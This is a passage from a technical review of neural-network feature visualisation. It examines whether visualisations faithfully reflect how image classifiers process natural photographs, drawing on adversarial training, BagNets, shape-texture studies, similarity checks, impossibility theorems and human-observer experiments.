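The regularisation that a clear picture requires is thus partly a property of the network. The two pictures in this example have the same proportions of fine and coarse, but only one of them is misleading. In the original unit, the penalty hides stripes to which the unit is very sensitive. In the retrained unit that sensitivity has mostly gone, so a picture with faint stripes is correct. (Real adversarial training isn't a smoothness penalty, of course. It discourages any sensitivity that an attacker can exploit, coarse or fine, unless it earns its keep in accuracy.)

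Engstrom and colleagues argue that their visualisations depend only on the model, so there is no prior whose contribution has to be separated out. This is true of the visualisation step, but the same paper describes adversarial training as a way to impose a human prior on what the network learns, by training it to ignore changes that people ignore. The preference for human-looking features therefore enters through the network's weights.

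This also limits what we can learn about ordinary classifiers from the clear pictures. The standard network was 76.1% accurate on ImageNet and the adversarially trained one 57.9%. Under attack, their accuracies were 0.1% and 35.2%. The two classifiers are quite different, so we can't use a recognisable picture from the second to work out what produced the noise in the first.

A more recent example comes from *joint energy-based models*, which classify images and also estimate how probable they are. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) applies one refinement procedure to models trained with different values of a setting α. The procedure changes an image in up to 20 steps to make it more probable under the model. The starting images combine the outline of one object with the texture of another. In models with a small α, refinement moves the image towards the texture, while in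 models with a larger α it strengthens the preference for shape. This procedure differs from activation maximisation, but its results also depend on how the network was trained.

### A generator applied to unfamiliar networks

Nguyen and colleagues also changed the classifier while keeping the same generator, which was trained on ImageNet photographs. They tried classifiers trained on MIT Places, a dataset of scenes, and on UCF-101, a dataset of human activity videos, and reported that the generator transferred well to both.

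In another, more informative test, CaffeNet was retrained on ImageNet photographs with the colour channels swapped, then visualised using the generator. The visualisations had the swapped colours. A generator trained on ordinary photographs would not favour those colours, so they must have come from the classifier.

The survey adds that the generator can also produce blurry and cut-up images, so it doesn't force every picture into an intact object. However, a generator that can produce a cut-up dog may still produce a whole one for a unit that responds equally to both.

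In two further cases, the researchers followed up the visualisations with tests on real inputs. They synthesised videos for an activity classifier and got frames in no particular order, such as jumbled moments from a basketball game. When they shuffled the frames of real videos, the classifier's top labels stayed similar. They also searched for images that made a captioning network produce "A bird is sitting on a branch", and got branches without birds. When they edited the bird out of a real photograph, the network still described a bird.

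The absence of a bird in the picture was more informative than its presence would have been, because a bird could have come from the prior. If the network produces its bird caption for a picture without a bird, the caption evidently doesn't depend on one being there.

### Five wheels and no bicycle

In *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, Brendel and Bethge (2019) built BagNets, classifiers that can't use the arrangement of parts. They modified a ResNet-50 so that each neuron in its last convolutional layer receives only a small square of the image, 9, 17 or 33 pixels across. A BagNet scores every square for every class and averages each class's scores. Moving a wheel from one side of the image to the other therefore changes the average only through the squares that overlap the wheel's edges.

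With 33-pixel squares, the network's top five guesses included the correct class for 87.6% of ImageNet photographs, compared with about 93% for an ordinary ResNet-50. With 17-pixel squares, the figure was 80.5%, about the same as AlexNet. Some of the most influential squares were unexpected. The network often identified the tench, a large fish, by fingers against a greenish background, because anglers hold up their catch for the camera.

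Brendel and Bethge point out that for such a network, an image of five unconnected wheels contains more evidence for "bicycle" than a photograph of a bicycle. Suppose each wheel contributes 3 to the total, and the frame and saddle contribute 1 each. The bicycle scores 8 and the five wheels score 15, so activation maximisation without a prior favours the wheels. As with the scattered pieces of a dog, a smoothness penalty doesn't prevent this, but a strong enough learned prior produces a complete bicycle.

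A viewer would naturally take that picture to mean that the network recognises the shape of a bicycle, and would wrongly expect a low score for a photograph of a repair shop with wheels hanging on the wall. The picture is therefore not faithful to the network, even though it is realistic, recognisable and strongly activating.

BagNets would therefore make a good control for any visualisation recipe. If a recipe produces whole bicycles from a BagNet, then a whole bicycle produced from another network is not evidence that the other network combines parts. The same control would test Yosinski and colleagues' argument that visualised beetles with structure more than 100 pixels long show that a network has learned whole objects. Neighbouring squares overlap, so even a BagNet might link short edges into a long outline.

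Some ordinary classifiers behave much like BagNets. Brendel and Bethge scrambled photographs with a texture-synthesis method that keeps local patterns but destroys the overall layout. VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, while people found the images much harder to recognise. Changes to parts of the image more than about 30 pixels apart also had nearly independent effects on VGG-16's scores. Mahendran and Vedaldi got scrambled geese and frogs from the same network, and these results support their explanation that a scrambled goose excites the class output about as well as an intact one. Deeper networks showed stronger interactions between distant parts, so the explanation may not extend to them.

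### Texture or local shape

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested whether people and networks classify images by shape or by texture when the two conflict. They used style transfer, which repaints one image with the surface patterns of another, to make 1,280 images such as a cat with elephant skin. Of the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time, ResNet-50 22.1% and VGG-16 17.2%.

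Geirhos and colleagues also trained a ResNet-50 on a version of ImageNet in which every photograph had the style of a random painting, and it then chose the shape 81% of the time. BagNets could not learn this version well. A BagNet using 9-pixel squares reached a top-five accuracy of 70.0% when trained and tested on ordinary ImageNet, but only 10.0% when trained and tested on the stylised images. The ResNet-50 result shows that a network's architecture doesn't fix how much it relies on texture, and Geirhos and colleagues suggest that texture is enough to classify ordinary ImageNet images.

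Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute the finding in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They argue that the elephant skin in such an image also contains pieces of contour, and that it covers the background as well as the cat, which gives texture an advantage in any network that averages over positions. Participants in the original experiment answered by clicking on silhouettes, which may have nudged them towards shape. Burgert and colleagues instead removed one kind of information at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They cut the image into a 3×3 or 6×6 grid and shuffled the pieces, or smoothed away texture while preserving edges. The table gives accuracy as a percentage of that on the original images.

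| | 3×3 shuffle | 6×6 shuffle | Texture smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 |
| Vision transformer trained with text (CLIP) | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that standard networks rely mostly on local shape, and that modern training reduces this reliance. The 6×6 result is hard to interpret, though. Each piece is about 37 pixels wide, so only about 2% of the 33-pixel squares in a shuffled image contain no seams. The shuffle would disrupt even a BagNet, which ignores arrangement. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that shuffling adds block-like artefacts.

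The distinction between texture and local shape hardly matters for feature visualisation, because both are local structure. The 3×3 column is more relevant because it shows that a standard ResNet-50 keeps most of its accuracy when large pieces of the object are in the wrong places. People do too, even though they perceive whole objects. The result therefore shows that the networks can classify objects without the right arrangement, but they may still use it.

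Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) add in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that many of the original conflict images are barely recognisable. When networks could choose from all 1,000 classes, they named the shape correctly in 4% of cases and the texture in 21%. The usual score also doesn't reflect overall accuracy, because it is a ratio: a network that is correct on 8% of shapes and 2% of textures scores the same as one that is correct on 80% and 20%. With clearer images and a score based on how highly the network ranks the right class, a standard ResNet-50 showed almost no preference, scoring 0.49 for texture compared with 0.77 on the older test.

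On the older test, 12 adversarially trained networks showed a large shift towards shape, but on Kim and colleagues' new test they showed no significant shift (p = 0.489). This doesn't prove that adversarial training has no effect on shape use. Kim and colleagues had also assumed in advance that there should be no shift, and they counted the result as evidence for their test. Still, the result makes it risky to explain the recognisable pictures from Engstrom and colleagues by saying that adversarial training teaches a network to use shape.

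### The same pieces in a different order

None of these tests isolates the arrangement of parts, which distinguishes a whole animal from scattered pieces. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* counts any contour as shape, however short. By contrast, *Does resistance to style-transfer equal Global Shape Bias?* (2023) defines global structure as the configuration of an object's local components.

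*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) tests holistic shape processing with pairs of images made by a diffusion model. Both images in a pair consist of the same 16 square pieces in different orders. For example, the pieces might form a wolf in one order and an elephant in the other. A network gets credit only if it classifies both images correctly. With nine possible categories, random guessing succeeds on about one pair in 81.

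BagNets scored close to chance, as expected. Among 86 models, ImageNet accuracy predicted the score poorly. A vision transformer trained on ImageNet labels got 23.6% of the pairs right, while SigLIP, a transformer of the same size trained to match images with text, got 77.8%, although their ImageNet accuracies were similar (76.4% and 75.0%). Adversarial training did not change the score, even though stronger versions steadily increased the preference for shape over texture. Training on stylised images barely improved the score either.

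Adversarial training makes unregularised pictures much more recognisable without making the network noticeably better at using the arrangement of parts. The pictures probably improve because the network loses fine-grained sensitivities, as in the wave example. A coherent picture from an adversarially trained network does not by itself show that the network needs a coherent object.

Once SigLIP has an output for each class, the two transformers would make a good pair for an experiment with a fixed recipe, because they are about equally accurate but differ greatly in how well they use spatial arrangement. If the recipe produced equally intact animals for both, the recipe would be responsible for the intactness. If only SigLIP's animals were intact, that would be much better evidence that a visualisation can reveal whether a network uses global structure.

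## Whether visualisations predict how a network processes natural images

In the experiments on altered networks, researchers mostly judged visualisations by eye. Another approach is to feed a visualisation back into the network and compare how the inner layers respond to it and to photographs. A visualisation for the "cat" output might excite that output through the same paw and whisker detectors as photographs of cats. It might instead reach a high score through inner-layer activity that no photograph produces, in which case we learn little from it about how the network recognises cats.

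### The similarity check

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) made this comparison in *Don't trust your eyes*, using the ImageNet classifier Inception-V1 (GoogLeNet). They visualised class outputs because we know what a class output should respond to, but not what an inner unit should.

For any two images, they took all the activations in one layer and computed Spearman's rank correlation. This replaces each activation with its rank within its own image and measures how well the two rankings agree. The result is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. They averaged it over three kinds of pair:

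- s_same, for two photographs of the same class
- s_diff, for two photographs of different classes
- s_vis, for a photograph and a visualisation of the same class

The score for a layer is

(s_vis − s_diff) / (s_same − s_diff)

so 1 means that the visualisation resembles photographs of its class as much as they resemble one another, and 0 means that it resembles them no more than photographs of other classes do. With invented values of 0.30 for s_same, 0.20 for s_diff and 0.22 for s_vis, the score is 0.2.

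The score was close to 0 through about the first two thirds of the layers. In many of those layers, a visualisation of a cat was about as similar to photographs of cats as a photograph of a pizza would be. The score rose in the last third. Two other measures of similarity, Pearson correlation and cosine similarity, led to the same conclusion.

A mismatch in the earliest layers need not matter much, since a useful visualisation could have unusual colours or edges. Geirhos and colleagues object to the low similarity in the middle layers, where a visualisation that explains how the network processes photographs should activate similar detectors of object parts. They also warn that the rise in similarity in later layers doesn't prove that the earlier layers processed the image in the same way. The search increases the class output, so the layers just before it must respond in a way that makes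 it high, whatever happened earlier.

The exact layer at which the score starts to rise is less certain than the overall pattern. Comparing every pair of validation photographs in all 138 layers and sublayers would have taken about 1,800 years, so Geirhos and colleagues used ten random classes, ten visualisations of each and a sample of the pairs. They also smoothed the curve over seven neighbouring layers. Where s_same and s_diff are nearly equal, a small error in s_vis changes the score a lot, so they left out the few layers where the difference was below 0.01.

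The comparison also depends on position, because the correlation matches values point by point. The largest layer has 802,816 values, one for each of 64 channels at each point of a 112 by 112 grid. Scattering dog heads across a visualisation would therefore lower its score even if each head activated the right channels. Photographs of dogs also differ in layout, which lowers s_same, but they rarely have heads all over the frame. Averaging each channel over the grid before comparing would show how much of the mismatch comes from layout rather than content.

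Geirhos and colleagues tested whether any unfamiliar image would score badly by recomputing s_same and s_diff with photographs from two other collections. ImageNet-V2 has new photographs of ImageNet's classes, on which standard networks lose 10 to 15% of their accuracy, and NINCO has only objects from outside those classes. In both collections, photographs of the same class resembled one another much more than visualisations resembled ImageNet photographs, except in the last few layers. Unfamiliarity therefore doesn't explain the visualisations' low scores, unless they are far more unfamiliar to the network than photographs of unknown objects are.

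### A single point on the sweep

All the visualisations in the check used the default settings of Lucent, a software library. These include random rotation, random rescaling and about half as much jitter as in *Feature Visualization*. The result therefore covers one network at one regularisation strength, and doesn't show whether stronger regularisation would raise or lower the score.

A stronger smoothness penalty would probably make visualisations better predictors of how a network processes natural images in its early layers, which respond to fine patterns that photographs rarely contain. It is less clear why the penalty would help in the middle layers if the parts in the visualisations remain scattered.

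Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to distinguish visualisations from photographs, and it classified 99.49% of unseen images correctly. When they switched off jitter, rotation and rescaling, the visualisations looked substantially different, but the network detected them just as reliably. The standard transformations evidently don't make visualisations nearly realistic enough for a detector to classify them as photographs.

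Görgün and colleagues made a related comparison for VITAL, the method that matches the network's responses to reference photographs. They plotted responses from the last layer before the class outputs on a two-dimensional map that tends to keep similar images close together. In ResNet50, photographs of five dog breeds formed five clusters. Visualisations from the older Fourier method were all in one spot, away from every photograph, while VITAL's were in the middle of the clusters for their breeds.

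VITAL optimises for something close to this result, and the map covers only one late layer. More surprisingly, pictures from DeepInversion were also in the right clusters, although Görgün and colleagues found it hard to see a dog in them. A picture can therefore resemble photographs in a late layer even when a person can't recognise what it shows.

A high similarity score would not prove that a visualisation is faithful, either. Photographs that strongly excite a unit pass the check simply because they are photographs. Geirhos and colleagues describe a unit that responds only to grass, in a network trained on photographs where every cow stands on grass. A realistic visualisation of a cow in a field would pass, and a viewer would wrongly conclude that the unit detects cows. Learned priors could therefore raise the score just by making every visualisation more like a photograph.

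### Units with the same extremes

Even a perfect search has limits, and Geirhos and colleagues prove theorems about them. Here f is the function that gives the unit's activation, and pixel values and activations both lie between 0 and 1. The user receives four things:

- the highest activation, f_max
- an image that produces it, x_max
- the lowest activation, f_min
- an image that produces it, x_min

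The user tries to predict the activation f(x) for a new image x from the visualisations. The theorems cover exact prediction, prediction to within some error, and the easier task of saying whether f(x) is closer to the maximum activation f_max or the minimum f_min.

Someone who ignores both images can guess halfway between f_max and f_min and be off by at most half the range. For neural networks in general, no rule for using the images can guarantee a smaller error.

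A small example shows why. Morph x_min gradually into x_max, which shows, say, a dog's head. Let t be the fraction of the way, and let the activations of two units follow straight lines between these values:

| | t = 0 | t = 0.5 | t = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit A | 0 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Unit B | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |

If all other images give activations in between, the units have the same x_min, x_max, f_min and f_max, so the user sees the same pictures for both. Unit A responds strongly only to an almost complete head, while unit B responds strongly even to a faint hint of one. Any prediction for the halfway image is wrong by at least 0.4 for one of the two. The user can't reliably do the easier task either, because the right answer is "closer to the minimum" for A and "closer to the maximum" for B. As 0.1 and 0.9 move towards 0 and 1, the unavoidable error rises to half the range, which is no better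 than the blind guess. The proof uses a pair of this kind.

Knowing more about the function helps less than one might expect. In the table, "no" means that the two images and their activations can't guarantee a correct answer:

| What the user knows about f | Can the user predict f(x), exactly or approximately? | Can the user tell whether f(x) is closer to f_max or f_min? |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | no | no |
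| it is a neural network, even one that fits its training data as well as possible | no | no |
| it consists of linear pieces | no | no |
| it only rises, or only falls, as pixel values increase | no | no |
| it is convex (it never rises above a straight line between two of its points) | no | no |
| its steepness has a known limit | no | only if the limit is low |
| it is a weighted sum of two or more pixels plus a constant | no | no |
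| it is a weighted sum of one pixel plus a constant | yes | yes |
| it is constant | yes | yes |

The steepness row is the most interesting for real networks. Suppose the user knows that the slope of the activation never exceeds 1.2 per full length of the morph. That rules out both A and B, whose steepest parts have a slope of 1.8. The activation must then lie between 0.4 and 0.6 halfway along the morph, and between 0.1 and 0.3 a quarter of the way along. The user can therefore be sure that the activation at the quarter point is closer to the minimum than to the maximum.

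Ordinary classifiers are very steep in some directions. Adversarially trained ones are less steep, so the theorems give some support to the idea that their visualisations are more informative. Geirhos and colleagues found that visualisations and photographs produced more similar ranges of activation in an adversarially trained ResNet50 than in a standard network. For some units, a few photographs excited the unit slightly more than its visualisation did. These results don't show that the network is smooth enough for a guarantee.

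Geirhos and colleagues show that, in practice, people can build networks whose visualisations do not match the networks' behaviour on photographs.

### A case where regularisation makes prediction possible

It seems odd that even a weighted sum of two pixels is unpredictable. The reason is that pixel values have limits. Consider an image with a left pixel x₁ and a right pixel x₂, and two units:

- first unit: 0.9x₁ − 0.1x₂ + 0.1
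- second unit: 0.1x₁ − 0.9x₂ + 0.9

Both units reach their maximum activation of 1 when the left pixel is white and the right one is black, and their minimum of 0 when the colours are reversed. But the first unit depends mainly on the left pixel and the second mainly on the right, so an all-white image gives an activation of 0.9 in the first and 0.1 in the second.

Geirhos and colleagues remark that regularisation could make units of this kind predictable, and the two-pixel example shows how. The penalty ½λ‖x − ½‖² grows as the pixels move away from mid-grey. When it is subtracted from the objective, each pixel settles at ½ + w/λ, where w is its weight, unless that value is outside the range 0 to 1.

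| λ | Picture for the first unit | Picture for the second unit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| 2 | (0.95, 0.45) | (0.55, 0.05) |

At λ = 0.1 the pictures are identical. At λ = 2 the pictures differ from grey in proportion to the weights, so someone who knows λ and a picture's activation can work out the whole function. Stronger regularisation has made the pictures more informative, even though it has lowered their activation.

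In a real network the benefit is much more limited. At an exact maximum away from the pixel limits, the gradient of the activation equals λ times the gradient of the penalty. The picture therefore shows how the unit responds to tiny changes in that one image, but units that respond the same way there can differ everywhere else. A sweep gives this information for more images, along with the upper bounds on activation derived earlier. But some images don't maximise the objective at any strength, like the earlier candidate with an activation of 8 and a penalty of 3. Lowering its activation to 1 would not change any picture in the sweep.

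### Guarantees and typical units

The theorems concern guarantees that hold for every unit in a class of functions and every possible input, including static that doesn't occur in natural images. A visualisation could fail to meet this standard and still be faithful, since faithfulness concerns natural images.

The result in the row about well-trained networks is also weaker than it seems. Geirhos and colleagues prove it using training data chosen to suit the counterexample, with every possible image equally likely and labels drawn to match the function. ImageNet is nothing like this, and training on it may produce few units like A and B. Geirhos and colleagues reply that their counterexamples are simple functions that training could easily produce. They leave the typical case open, and note that the theorems are compatible with people predicting activations better than chance.

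Geirhos and colleagues tested one of the theory's predictions on trained units, that simpler functions should be easier to interpret. For 84 units of Inception-V1, they started from photographs that strongly excited each unit, ran gradient ascent and measured how much the gradient changed direction between steps. Units whose gradient turned less in the first steps had somewhat better interpretability scores in an earlier study with people (the correlation between turning and score was −0.36). How far the whole path strayed from a straight line barely correlated with the scores (0.02). These results support the prediction only weakly, as the researchers acknowledge.

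In another respect, the theorems set too low a standard for prediction. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020) reports that visualisations nearly always produced about ten times the activation of natural images. For a unit whose activation can't fall below zero, every photograph's activation would then be closer to the minimum than to the maximum. A user could always answer the easier task correctly without knowing which photographs activate the unit most.

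### Starting from a photograph

*Feature Accentuation* (2024) responds to the similarity check with a method that starts from a photograph instead of noise and penalises departure from it. If x₀ is the photograph and h(x) is the list of activations that image x produces in one early layer, the method maximises

a(x) − λ‖h(x) − h(x₀)‖

At each step, the program takes 16 random crops of the changing image and the same crops of the photograph, so that the penalty compares matching regions. It also uses the preconditioning from *Feature Visualization*. It doesn't use a second network or a collection of photographs as a prior. At λ = 0, new patterns appear all over the photograph, and at a very large λ, the photograph barely changes. At intermediate values, the method exaggerates details already in the photograph.

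Measuring departure from the photograph in an early layer works better than measuring it in pixels. Suppose one image is plain dark grey (0.4), another is plain light grey (0.6), and a third has fine stripes of the two greys. The average squared difference per pixel is 0.04 between the plain images, but only 0.02 between the striped image and either plain one. A pixel penalty therefore penalises adding faint stripes less than brightening the whole image, even though people notice stripes much more readily and early layers respond to them more strongly. Faint patterns spread across the background with a pixel penalty, while a penalty in a very late layer let new objects fill the photograph.

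To check whether the network processes visualisations as it does natural images, the researchers took 1,751 correctly classified photographs from 50 random ImageNet classes. They optimised each one towards its own class for 100 steps, at λ = 0, 1, 2, 5 and 10. They then used Pearson correlation to compare each resulting image's activations in every layer of Inception-V1 with those of photographs from the same class, excluding the one it started from.

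Conventional visualisations again had low correlations through most of the network. On average, the accentuated photographs correlated more strongly with photographs of their class than those photographs did with one another. Moderate regularisation gave clearly better results than none. The strongest setting did very well in early layers but worse in later ones. The paper plots these results without a table of values, so the differences are hard to quantify.

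This seems to be the only published similarity check at several regularisation strengths. Strength clearly affects how closely the network's processing of a visualisation resembles its processing of natural images, and the highest strength tested isn't the best. However, the regularisation penalised departure from a particular photograph, so the result may not carry over to total variation or jitter. The test also included no values between λ = 0 and λ = 1, although the researchers used λ = 0.1 in other experiments.

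Much of the high score comes from starting with a photograph. A program that returned the photograph unchanged would match other photographs of the class as well as any ordinary photograph does. At a very high λ the method does almost this, which may be why the later layers lose their advantage. The useful finding is that moderate settings visibly change the image while the network still processes it like a natural one. The path experiment only pushed photographs towards the class they already belonged to. A harder test would turn an iguana into a school bus and compare the result with photographs of school buses.

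A picture can score higher than photographs without being more natural, although the paper calls its highest-scoring pictures "super-natural". Suppose each photograph's activations are the sum of a pattern common to the class and an equally large individual variation. Two photographs then have a correlation of 0.5, while the common pattern alone has a correlation of 0.71 with each of them. Any image that keeps only what is typical of the class will therefore score higher than real photographs, so the score to aim for is that of the photographs themselves.

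An accentuated photograph can also mislead in a way that the similarity check misses. When the researchers altered the iguana photograph to activate the classes it had activated least, school-bus details appeared, although the network had detected nothing like a school bus in the original. The altered picture shows what would raise the activation, which may not be what raised it originally. To address this, the researchers reveal the changes only in regions that already activate the unit, judged against many photographs instead of one. They also acknowledge that staying close to a photograph could hide spurious features that a freer search would expose.

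A further experiment tested the effect of random weights, which is rarely studied. The researchers replaced the weights of more and more layers with random numbers while keeping λ at 0.1. At first, a photograph of a junco, a small bird, changed towards seemingly random targets instead of the chosen birds. Eventually it stopped changing because the penalty outweighed the activation. The pictures therefore depend on what the network has learned.

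### A sweep that could settle the matter

Testing whether stronger regularisation brings visualisations closer to the network's normal processing would require repeating the similarity check at many strengths of an ordinary regulariser. An adequate experiment might use 50 random classes, ten starting images per class and ten strengths, or 5,000 pictures per regulariser. This is feasible, since *Feature Accentuation* needed 8,755 pictures for its path experiment and used two consumer graphics cards.

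The regularisation strengths should cover the range in which the picture changes. *Feature Accentuation* found that range by trying values of λ from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁶ and recording how far the result moved from the photograph. This range differed considerably between Inception-V1 and VGG11, but much less between photographs in the same network. The same approach would work for total variation, by choosing values of λ so that the penalty falls by roughly equal amounts from each value to the next. Jitter has no penalty to record, so one could choose its ranges by how much the picture's spectrum changes.

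At each strength, the experimenters would record three things:

1. The activation of the finished picture, without jitter, alongside the activations of ordinary photographs of the class.
2. Its realism, measured by a different network from the one under study, so that the score doesn't simply repeat the third measurement.
3. Its similarity in every layer to photographs of its own class and, separately, to photographs of other classes.

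The comparison with other classes is needed because a picture can become more like photographs in general without becoming more like its own class. Suppose stronger smoothing raises a cat picture's correlation with photographs of cats from 0.10 to 0.28. With the earlier values of 0.30 for s_same and 0.20 for s_diff, its score on the check would rise from −1 to 0.8. But if its correlation with other classes also rose, from 0.09 to 0.27, the gap between the two correlations would still be 0.01, and the picture would be more photographic but no more cat-like.

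Activation also needs to be controlled, because it tends to fall as λ rises, and that alone might make the network process a picture more like a natural image. The experiment should therefore include a second set of runs that all stop at the same activation, such as that of a typical photograph of the class. Matching activation is unlikely to be enough to make the pictures natural. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* limited the search in this way, and the pictures looked no more like photographs. They had much less colour contrast and hardly resembled anything meaningful.

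The possible results would have quite different implications:

| What happens as strength rises, at equal activation | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| Realism rises, but similarity to the picture's own class rises no faster than similarity to other classes | The regulariser improves the picture's appearance without making it a better guide to how the network processes the class |
| Similarity to its own class rises faster, including in the middle layers | Stronger regularisation moves the picture towards the network's normal route for that class |
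| The advantage for its own class peaks and then shrinks | There is a best strength, and researchers can find it by measurement instead of by eye |
| Similarity rises only in the last layers | The picture reaches the right output by an unusual route at every strength |

The second result would be the most favourable, but the visualisation of a cow for a grass unit could also produce it, so the experimenters would need to edit photographs too. If a dog's body appears behind its head at higher strengths, they could remove the bodies from photographs of dogs, leave the heads, and measure the activation again. A clear drop, larger than the drop from removing an equal area of background, would be evidence that the body in the visualisation reflects something the unit responds to. If the activation stayed the same, the body would more likely have come from the regulariser, or from a property of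 the network that has little effect on how it processes photographs.

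## Experiments with human observers

Feature visualisations are for people to look at, so measurements inside the network can't settle whether they are useful. Researchers have asked participants to do three rather different things with them:

- name the object in the picture
- say how much they like the picture, or how well it fits a word or a set of photographs
- predict how the unit will respond to a new image

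Only the third tests whether a visualisation is faithful, because a picture can score well on the other two just by looking like a good picture of a dog.

### Choosing between two photographs

The usual prediction task comes from *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. A participant sees nine images that strongly excite one channel of Inception-V1 and nine that excite it very weakly. The participant also sees two new photographs and must choose the one that strongly excites the channel. Guessing gives 50% accuracy. The eighteen reference images are either ImageNet photographs or visualisations made with the standard recipe from *Feature Visualization*.

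Ten people familiar with convolutional networks took part in the first experiment, which covered 45 channels. They were right 82% of the time with visualisations, 92% with photographs, and close to 50% with no reference images. With photographs they were also more confident and about 3.7 seconds faster. A second experiment had 23 participants, 13 of them laypeople, and covered 80 channels. Participants were right 91% of the time with photographs but only 72% with visualisations, so the benefit of visualisations seems to vary a lot with the channels or the participants. Laypeople did about as well as experts.

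One could object that photographs have an unfair advantage here because the new images are also photographs. The researchers reply that the purpose of explaining a unit is to understand its response to natural images. This seems right for "faithful" as used here, but it doesn't establish whether participants understood the channel or just matched similar scenes.

The task is also easy by design. In the main condition, both new photographs came from roughly the 110 most extreme of the 50,000 in the validation set, one from the top and one from the bottom. Units A and B from the impossibility theorems agree at the extremes and differ only in between, so a participant could answer every such question correctly and still not know which unit they were looking at.

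The 50% baseline may also be wrong. If the weakly activating images are full of corn, a participant can rule out a photograph of corn without knowing what the channel detects. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replacing the strongly activating images with photographs from the middle of each unit's activation range, which carry almost no information about the unit. Accuracy was still 60.0% for a ResNet-50 (62 participants) and 53.6% for a vision transformer (46 participants), above the 50% expected from guessing.

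This matters for *Scale alone does not improve mechanistic interpretability in vision models* (2023), in which Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel used the task to compare nine networks, with 80 units from each. They concluded that more capable networks aren't necessarily easier to interpret. Colin and colleagues reported that participants scored 83% on the ResNet-50 and 80% on the vision transformer. Relative to the corrected baselines, the transformer scores higher, at about 26 points above its baseline compared with 23 for the ResNet-50.

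Ruling images out may also account for part of the advantage of photographs over visualisations, since adding weakly activating images helped participants more when the references were photographs. It can't explain the whole advantage, because participants who saw a single strongly activating image and no weak ones still did better with photographs (73%) than with visualisations (about 64%).

### Hiding part of a photograph

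Feature visualisations are supposed to help people tell which part of an image excites a unit. A photograph of a bird on a branch, for example, doesn't show whether the unit responds to the bird or the branch. Zimmermann (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested whether visualisations help by showing participants two copies of one photograph, each with a different patch hidden, and asking them to predict which would excite the unit more. Someone who knows that the unit responds to the bird should choose the copy in which the bird is visible.

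Zimmermann ran the experiment online with a large group and also with experts. Participants were right 68% of the time with visualisations and 60% with none. The visualisations helped only a little, and they had no substantial advantage over simpler alternatives such as strongly activating photographs. This is a problem for the argument that weaker regularisation separates causes from mere correlations, because even though it may do so in principle, people don't seem to benefit much from it.

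Fel and colleagues used the same kind of task to test MACO, their fixed-spectrum method. They analysed answers from 174 people, after excluding 17 who did significantly worse than chance. Of the four groups, one saw visualisations from the older Fourier method, two saw MACO's (one with and one without a mask that fades out unimportant regions), and one saw none. Everyone answered 57 questions about 19 class outputs in VGG16, ResNet50 and a vision transformer. For each question, they chose which of two partly hidden photographs they thought "the machine" favoured.

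The results are in odds, the number of right answers per wrong one. Compared with seeing nothing, MACO multiplied the odds by about 2.5 without the mask and 2.0 with it. Someone who would be right 60% of the time without help would be right 79% of the time with unmasked MACO and 75% with masked MACO. Both MACO groups did significantly better than the Fourier group, which did not differ significantly from the group that saw nothing.

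The two experiments are compatible with the same small benefit from the older visualisations, so they don't show that these visualisations are useless. The reported differences imply that the older visualisations multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 1.3, and the increase from 60% to 68% that Zimmermann found corresponds to a factor of about 1.4.

MACO's result is the best evidence that changing the regularisation can improve prediction as well as appearance. But all the units were class outputs, such as "broccoli" and "llama". A participant who recognises broccoli in the visualisation can choose the copy where the broccoli is visible, without learning anything else about the network. Fel and colleagues made this harder in some questions by hiding two different parts of the same object, though they don't report those questions separately. A fifth group that saw only the class name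 would have shown how much the visualisations add to it.

The placement of the patches also makes a big difference to the results. In a pilot with 42 people, Fel and colleagues placed one of the two patches where it left the activation highest, as Zimmermann had done. That patch often covered only background, and people who saw no visualisation were right 83% of the time. The researchers changed the placement because people could do the task using common sense alone.

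### Rating, naming and predicting in one paper

Görgün and colleagues ran two studies of VITAL, which matches a network's inner responses to those for reference photographs. The first, with 58 participants, had three parts:

1. Given a class name, participants rated from 1 to 5 how well a visualisation reflected it.
2. Given photograph crops that strongly excite an inner unit, they rated how well a visualisation matched the crops.
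3. Given only a visualisation of a class output, they described it in a word or a short phrase. A language model then measured how close the description was to the true class name.

VITAL did better than the other methods in all three parts. In the first two, it received around ten times as many ratings of 4 or 5. In the third, its median similarity to the true name was more than 0.2 higher, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

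Participants were not asked to predict anything about the network in any of the three parts. In the second part, they judged something very close to VITAL's objective, so a high rating shows only that the picture resembles the crops. Irrelevant grass that appears in most of the crops could also raise the rating.

The second study did ask its 42 participants for predictions, using partly hidden photographs and units from ResNet50. Participants also rated their confidence, with 3 as the highest rating.

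| Method | Class outputs, correct | Confidence | Inner units, correct | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier | 90.5% | 2.45 | 87.3% | 2.05 |
| MACO | 92.9% | 2.51 | 88.9% | 2.14 |
| DeepInversion | 100% | 2.62 | not applicable | not applicable |
| VITAL | 100% | 2.81 | 95.2% | 2.43 |

The differences here are much smaller. The percentages for inner units are consistent with a total of 126 answers per method, which would make 120 correct for VITAL and 112 for MACO. A difference of eight answers is small, particularly with only nine inner units. Görgün and colleagues don't report accuracy for people who saw no visualisation, which would be useful to know given the 83% in MACO's pilot.

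### A better name without a better prediction

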